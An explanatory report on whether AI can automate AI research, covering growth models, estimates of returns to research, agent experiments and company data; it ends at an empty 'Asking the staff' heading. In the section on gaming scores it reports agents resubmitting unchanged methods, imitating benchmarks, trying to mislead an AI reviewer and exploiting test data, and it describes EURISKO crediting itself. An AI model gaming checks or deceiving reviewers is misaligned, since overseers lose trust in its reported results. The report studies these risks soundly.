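Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each task. In practice, a team may be able to make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, for instance by running many quick tests instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. The first two correspond to p and s in Amdahl's law. Economists usually describe the third with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

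A common formula with this property is the constant-elasticity production function. If machine work M and human work H matter equally at the start,

output = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Machines and people are complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one. (At exactly one, output is the square root of M × H.) The table shows what happens if machine work grows 100-fold while human work stays the same. It assumes competitive markets, in which people and machines earn what an extra unit of their work adds to output.

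| σ | Output | Human share of income | Total human income | Output lost if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times as high | 99% | 3.9 times as high | 100% |
| 1 (borderline) | 10 times as high | 50% | 10 times as high | 100% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times as high | 9% | 5.5 times as high | 17% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50 times as high | 1% | Unchanged | 1% |

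When the two are complements, people become the scarce input and receive nearly all the income, but output can at most double. When they are substitutes, output grows much more and people's share of income shrinks. People may still earn more in total, as they do with σ at 2 compared with σ at 0.5, even though their share is far smaller.

The last column is a better guide to influence, because an employer has to listen to workers if everything stops without them. With σ at 2, a general strike would have cut output by 75 per cent before the machines multiplied, but would cut it by only 17 per cent afterwards. People have become richer but much easier to ignore. They may have other sources of influence, such as votes or property, which the formula leaves out.

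In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this kind of function to model automation. They treated tasks as complements but let machines take over more of them over time. Cheaper machine work reduces the machines' share of income, as in the first row, while each newly automated task increases it. If the two effects balance, people can keep a substantial share of income for a long time even as machines do more of the tasks.

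Full automation removes this protection. In a review of the research, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output. Automating research would speed up these changes but might not be enough to cause them.

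### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Most models of AI research start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it says that

speed of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this model, the growth rate of AI software is δ × R^λ × A^(−β), where A is the level of the software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research can be divided among more researchers. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find after researchers have found the easy ones.

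Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates if r is above one.

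Small differences in r greatly change how fast A grows. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take just under six years. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about 30 years. With r at 1.2, the equation gives infinitely good software after less than eight years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that in natural systems, growth of this kind normally turns into an S-curve long before reaching infinity.

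Even in the slow case, software improves about a thousandfold without any human researchers. A low r would give everyone else more time to adjust, but AI would still replace the researchers.

### Published estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r can be estimated from past data as the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed level of performance, while staff numbers at leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. In logarithmic terms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

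He compares this with estimates by four other groups. One group is Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Erdil and Besiroglu later helped found Mechanize.

| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, mainly the computation needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
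| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several kinds of software | Not given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates of r are a little above one, but most of the ranges also include values below one. Laboratories bought far more computing power during the same years, and if this contributed to their discoveries, the estimates are too high because counting only staff understates how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli's two growth rates also come from different periods. His staff figures begin in late 2022, and his main efficiency figures cover April 2024 to November 2025.

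Using a constant r also assumes that research can be divided equally well among any number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges this. Adding researchers speeds up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. That may be possible with thousands of researchers but much harder with billions. If so, λ would fall as the number of AI researchers grew, and an r measured in human laboratories would be a poor guide to automated ones. The article still concludes that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion, though these constraints might delay it.

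### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, also objects to r because it treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a good one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model applies Aghion, Jones and Jones's approach to AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. If efficiency improves alone, the tasks that only people can do limit research, and if capability improves alone, the same computers have to cover more tasks without being able to run any more AI researchers.

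Like Amdahl's law, the model has a ceiling on what can be achieved with unlimited AI labour while people do the remaining tasks. If AI can do a share p of the tasks, the ceiling is

1 / (1 − p)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is zero, this is the same as before, so at 80 per cent automation the limit is five. At a σ of 0.5 the limit is 25, and at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses from an Epoch AI model, it is about 62. A modest ability to work around missing tasks therefore makes a human bottleneck much less restrictive. Nobody has measured this ability well for AI research, and Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83.

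He estimates how fast capability grows from METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. On METR's software and research tasks, this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people still did half of all research, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

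This calculation assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But some of the hardest work in research may not take long. A senior scientist can decide in an hour to abandon a project, and the decision may depend on years of experience. If humans still have to do tasks like this, capability is growing more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

Tadepalli estimates that the return on capability is 3.45, well above the 1 needed for acceleration, while the return on efficiency is 1.07. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, as it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.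 No simulation in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research tasks. But if efficiency is the bottleneck, computing power is scarce and human work is not. His equations imply that the human share of the value of research then falls towards zero, which could leave people with almost no bargaining power.

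### Chips, money and other sources of feedback

AI could help design chips as well as improve software, and income from AI can pay for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these connections in a model of several research sectors that benefit from each other's discoveries.

Sectors can accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 per cent and chip research by 0.4 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 per cent and software research by 0.4 per cent. Progress in either one alone would slow down, because 0.7 is less than one. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each becomes 1.1 per cent faster, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

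Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, and they find that bottlenecks do not change this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. However, full automation of software research is a strong assumption, because it is the very point people disagree about. The simulation is more useful for showing how little automation might be needed in other sectors.

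Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, after AI has automated AI research, at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The article draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, so these odds are not independent support for the simulation.

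The loops also differ in speed and in how much they depend on people. A software improvement can spread through a company's computers in days, whereas a new chip factory takes years and needs builders, suppliers and planning permission. If software alone is not enough, many more people would be involved, at least until robots could do their work.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computers both to think and to test their ideas. If experiments are essential, a laboratory with a million of these systems and no extra chips would soon have more ideas than it could test.

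Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. Computing power and employees are probably substitutes if companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, and probably complements if they kept the proportions about the same.

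Measured this way, σ is 2.58, so computing power and researchers are good substitutes. But an experiment that was large enough to be informative in 2016 may be far too small today. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments required more computing power as the models grew, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

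If σ is above one, software progress can accelerate whenever r is above one. If σ is below one, experiments eventually limit progress however many AI researchers there are. Software progress could then accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could have produced an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

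Their data are not enough to show which calculation is right. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They acknowledge that this means assuming a constant number of large experiments, which makes the second result especially unreliable. The proportion is also in doubt. They took it from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI has estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on final training runs.

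A shortage of computing power would slow AI progress without making people more necessary. A laboratory could replace all its researchers with AI and still have to wait for experiments. But it would have less reason to replace them quickly, since people could think and check results while experiments ran.

### How much today's AI contributes

Estimates of r mainly concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

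1. The return to research, which is equivalent to r. They use a value of 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
2. The increase in research effort from more capable AI.
3. The increase in AI capability from more efficient software. They estimate this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than one. The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

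For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably much too high.

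But they think the feedback is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the current effect. In a note on the same work, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

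This result is compatible with Tadepalli's, because the loop can be too weak today and become strong enough later. Both put the return to research close to one, but Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI helps now, while Tadepalli asks what would happen if automation and efficiency kept improving at recent rates.

It could also become strong enough for a while and then weaken. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches and leaves people the fruit it cannot reach. A burst of discoveries would therefore show that AI had begun to contribute to research, but not that it could do all of it. Gains are also limited if training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Even an infinite improvement in that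 process would at most double overall efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration confined to AI research and other work with easily checked results, such as mathematics and programming. AI could then replace its own developers long before it could replace most other workers. They think this narrower acceleration is more likely in the near term than one across the whole economy.

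Better data would narrow the range of possibilities. Companies know how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research, but they do not publish the breakdown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives first priority to finding out how far companies have automated their research.

### Goals, checks and ownership

In these models, A is a single number, and a higher value is always better. Tadepalli assumes that a company divides its people and computers between tasks to produce as much research as possible. Nobody in the model can prefer a safer product or a different kind of AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste and a company's decision to automate for future work. They also note that people might keep research jobs that AI could do, because of regulation or because companies are slow to change.

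This matters most when the remaining human work is checking. Suppose human checks take up 5 per cent of a project and AI does everything else 100 times faster. The project would then run about 17 times as fast, or 100 times as fast if AI did the checks too. In the model, the company therefore becomes almost six times faster by removing its last human safeguard. The equations leave out the harm from mistakes that only a person would have caught. In the simulated mathematics conference, where agents learned to fool the proof checker, measured progress could have risen sharply while real progress stopped. Anthropic argues that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would become much more important if they could fully build their own successors. In the economic models, that is also when companies have the strongest incentive to remove people.

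The incentive to remove human checks is much weaker if experiments are the bottleneck. If half of the project is experiments that nobody can speed up, removing the human checks makes the project only about 10 per cent faster. A government or company that wanted to keep people involved would therefore find that easier when computing power was scarce.

The models also leave out who owns the machines, and therefore who receives the machines' share of income. When people and machines are perfect substitutes and machine work grows 100-fold, that share reaches 99 per cent of an income that is 50 times as large. Everybody would be much richer if they owned equal parts of the machines, but if a few people owned them all, everybody else would earn what they did before. Even equal ownership might not preserve human influence, since somebody who receives a company's dividends through a pension fund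 usually has little say in what the company builds.

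## Experiments with AI doing research, alone and with people

The economic models depend on an estimate of how much research AI can do, and companies publish little data that would help produce one. Experiments offer more direct evidence. Researchers give a task to AI agents and compare the results with people's work. These agents are language models connected to software that lets them run programs and work for days. Each experiment removes only some of the human roles.

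### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could do everything from choosing a method to writing the paper. They gave it the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

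They rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

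The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors', tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The agents could also consult a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents added caveats and kept the same basic approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

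Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. That knowledge might explain a slightly harsh score, but both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit and contained conclusions that did not follow from their evidence. A bigger uncertainty is how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising measurable scores, AI could replace most of the researchers without passing this test.

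### Research with a score

The same model did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study partly from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering users. Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and posted the result for the other agents to read. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved the small model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

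For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and there were only about four human ideas per problem, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. If the scores of human and AI ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. But an employer may not care whether an agent wins through better ideas or through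 many cheap attempts.

Another part of the study better tests whether people still need to direct such work. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. But people had still chosen the problems, built the tests and written the rules, and the agents drew heavily on published human research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used one basic technique, which built on earlier published work. The agents closed 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score with a literature review, and 21 per cent in a single trial without one.

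In an experiment closer to AI training its own successor, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 produce training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 was working towards that same audit, so the result is only weak evidence about behaviour that the audit did not cover.

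In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, AI agents worked on how to train a strong model with answers from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of zero means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of one means it does as well as it would have with correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

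Anthropic also gives its new models a narrower engineering task, speeding up code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in 2026. The model replaces the engineer who would have optimised the code, but it does not make research 52 times as fast. If running such code took up a tenth of a project, the project would finish only about 10 per cent sooner.

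Anthropic has a stake in these results because it built the models and helped design the tests. Researchers mostly from universities and public institutes ran the open-ended test, which had the worst result. But the kind of task probably explains more of the difference than who ran the test, because Opus 4.8 produced both the rejected papers and the successful training methods.

The successful tasks were also short. Half-hour training runs let an agent try an idea, see the score and try again. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and each attempt to fix them would take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research would then progress more slowly than research on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

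### How agents game a score

An agent that works towards a score may find ways to raise it without doing the research. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might produce a higher score. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. Another AI did the detecting and may have missed some cases.

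How much agents cheat depends partly on how people set up the task. At a conference organised by AI Engineer (2026), Zhengyao Jiang, head of the company Weco, described agents building a fraud detector. When the rules on data access were loose, an agent could see the test data and exploited it in 13 ways. Stricter rules eliminated the problem. Jiang concluded that people will spend less time searching for solutions and more time designing the tests and limits for agents' searches.

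The problem is much older than language models. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, describes EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in 1981. The program could rewrite its own rules, and it rated each rule by the discoveries that rule had contributed to. One rule rose almost to the top of the ratings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

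These cases came to light because someone could check the results another way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of safety research have no such check, because success depends on judgement. Agents doing this research might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers could then train a more powerful system, wrongly believing it was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

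### Systems that improve AI systems

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that replaced the researchers who plan a training project and decide what to try next. It entered an Nvidia contest to make a model with 30 billion parameters better at solving logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, one agent repeated the standard training to measure random variation, and seven others tested changes to the data or the code. Another agent then read the results and wrote the plan for the next round. After several weeks without human intervention, the model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries.

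Shi and colleagues are most interested in a change of strategy partway through. The system had raised its score on an internal test to as much as 0.94, while its contest score stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. It then stopped pursuing the internal score and looked for changes that might raise the contest score while lowering the internal one. They call this a discovery. The behaviour is useful, but people had already instructed the planning agent, through fixed rules, to trust the contest's leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between the two. The system also checked that leaderboard every round, so some of its final score may reflect adaptation to the contest.

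People had also built and checked the code that every round started from. The agents were training a separate model, which did not take over the research afterwards. Apart from the notes in the plan, nothing they achieved made the next round's agents more capable.

Weco's AIDE² comes closer to recursion because it improves a research agent. Noqta, a technology blog, describes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent called AIDE solves machine-learning problems. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites AIDE's code, tests the new version and keeps it only if it scores higher. The outer loop made 100 attempts in eight days, rejected about 90 per cent of its proposed changes, and found seven successively better versions. The best ones beat the version Weco's engineers had refined for two years, even on benchmarks the outer loop had not used. Engineers did not tune the agent during the experiment,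 but people had designed the outer loop and its tests.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and others, proposes five levels for such systems. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* summarises them. At the lowest level, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the next, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs, and it adapts after release. At the highest level, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. An improvement counts only if it outlasts the task and later systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects one answer does not qualify.

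In this scheme, A-Evolve-Training and AIDE² fall between the lowest and highest levels, because they choose their own changes but people set most of the procedure. The preprint predicts that software engineering will move up the levels more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, but gives no dates.

The levels describe how much a system does without people, not how well it does it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore grades the evidence for improvement separately from human involvement. A robot could revise its own training without help and not improve, and one that people assisted throughout might make large and lasting gains.

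### Whether a better system is a better improver

In the intelligence explosion Good described, each improved system would also have to be better at making the next improvement. Some researchers now claim this of their own systems. *FreeEvolve* (2026) presents a process that learns from earlier attempts how to carry out a series of improvements, and reports that the process gets better with experience. *RSI-Prime* (2026) uses records of experiments in which agents trained other models to train models to run later experiments better.

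A rising score alone doesn't show that an agent has become better at making improvements. Suppose an agent raises a program's score from 50 to 60, and an improved agent then raises it from 60 to 65. The second gain is smaller, but the first agent had already made the easy improvements. A fair comparison gives both agents the original program and the same amount of computing power, then scores the results on tasks that neither agent used to choose its changes. If the first agent again reaches 60 and the improved agent reaches 64, the improved agent is better at making improvements.

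Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They checked how often researchers use it by reading 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed a better method of improvement and 23 reported some comparison, but only four compared earlier and later methods from the same starting point with the same budget. Of the 90 studies, 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete runs, so a lucky run could account for some of the gains. To show that improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the advantage kept growing.

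The other 22 claims may still be true, and companies may have run better tests without publishing them. But there is little public evidence of recursive gain. According to Huxiu, nobody has shown that AIDE²'s improved agents are better than the original at improving another agent.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, has broader doubts. His comments appear in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, which covers the five-level preprint summarised in UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. He points out that systems have improved through feedback for decades, using methods such as evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. He thinks it is far harder to build an AI that can do research on its own, develop its own training and hardware, and test the results in the real world.

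Bentley is right that feedback loops are not new, and no experiment has come close to the whole process he describes. But older systems searched within a space their programmers had defined, whereas the new agents read papers, write code and decide which experiment to run, which is a large part of a researcher's job. Researchers could therefore lose their jobs to AI even without any recursive gain.

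### People working with AI

Other experiments measure how AI affects people's work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but it made them 19 per cent slower. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Many had spent time checking and correcting AI-generated code that they then threw away.

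METR began a larger follow-up later that year, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR therefore thought the true benefit was probably larger, and decided to redesign the experiment. The first trial is now better evidence of how badly people judge their own productivity than of how current tools affect it.

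Neither trial included AI working alone, so we can't tell from them whether the programmers added anything to what the AI would have done. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone addressed that question in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding people hurt when the AI was better. People with AI also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images.

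Most of those experiments used older and narrower systems, but trials of language models have found the same problem in medicine. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a trial published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a group that used other sources.

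In both trials the machine was given a neat written summary of the case. In practice, patients have to decide what to mention, and doctors have to find out what they left out. People could also learn to work with AI better than these participants did. Still, the trials show that a person working with a machine won't necessarily catch its mistakes or take its good advice.

### What a person adds to a stronger machine

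Chess shows how a partnership can change as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The following year he played the first well-known game of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov attributed the win to how the amateurs worked with the machines. They knew which positions to examine more closely and when to distrust a chess program.

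As engines improved, people had less to correct. Suppose a player notices half of an engine's mistakes but also replaces three good moves in every 100 with bad ones.

| Engine's mistakes per 100 moves | Mistakes the player corrects | Good moves the player spoils | Mistakes left in the team's play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a player can go from useful to harmful without getting any worse. The player could avoid the harm by accepting every move, but would then add nothing. In correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days over a move, almost all games at world championship level now end in draws. A person can still choose an opening or decide how long the engines run, but that rarely changes the result. In chess, Licklider's interim of useful partnership seems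 to have lasted about 15 or 20 years.

Chess has an agreed definition of winning, but AI researchers have to decide which questions matter and what would count as an answer. The rejected NeurIPS papers suggest that in mid-2026 people were still much better at deciding what would count as an answer. Where people had already made both decisions by choosing the benchmarks, a human idea no longer improved the agents' results.

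*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers should build AI to do research with people rather than pursue systems that improve themselves alone. It accepts that AI will eventually outperform people on every measure, so it argues for keeping people in research on grounds of safety. People still play competitive chess because the organisers ban engines. A laboratory would also need a rule to keep researchers who no longer improved its results, but unlike in chess, its rivals would not have to follow the same rule.

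## Records from inside AI companies

In the experiments, researchers picked a handful of problems and set the rules. AI companies use agents every day on research they need done, so their records cover far more work, including tasks that nobody has turned into a test. But each company decides what to count and publish, and has investors, regulators and rivals to consider.

### What the companies count

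AI companies most often report the share of their new code that AI writes. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. For its code-completion tool, Google calculated such a share by dividing the characters that programmers accepted from the AI by all the characters they accepted or typed. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its working software in May 2026. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because a programmer who lets the AI finish a line has usually decided what the line should do, whereas an AI agent may have planned, written and tested a whole program.

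Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The increase began in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and sped up in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code is not necessarily better code.

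Thomas Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that the eightfold increase in merged code still implies a large gain for each researcher. If engineers spent half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needed both in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law would limit them to merging twice as much code, however fast coding became. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that quickly produced code can partly replace other work.

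The effect on research output depends on how much of the work was coding. If the elasticity of substitution is one, the borderline case in the economic models, and coding took half of the time, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding took a fifth of the time, the factor is about 1.5. Kwa thinks a gain of more than twofold is plausible, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which Anthropic's warning puts in doubt.

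Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude "leads" comes closer to measuring who directs the work. Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026. It produced these ratings itself, using its own models, and people still supervised the work. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly but helped with nothing else, research could go at most about 1.35 times as fast as before, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain would have to come at least partly from Claude helping with work that people lead.

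In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data. Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone fit very different forecasts. A straight line through them passes 50 per cent in February 2027 and reaches 100 per cent a year later. An S-curve through them passes 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent early in 2027. Neither curve allows for the remaining tasks being harder to automate than the first ones.

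OpenAI describes its progress with a milestone instead of a percentage. In September 2026 it said that it had reached its "automated research intern", which can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that people had still intervened in more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that were counted as successful. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is making "strong progress" towards this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

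### Asking the staff

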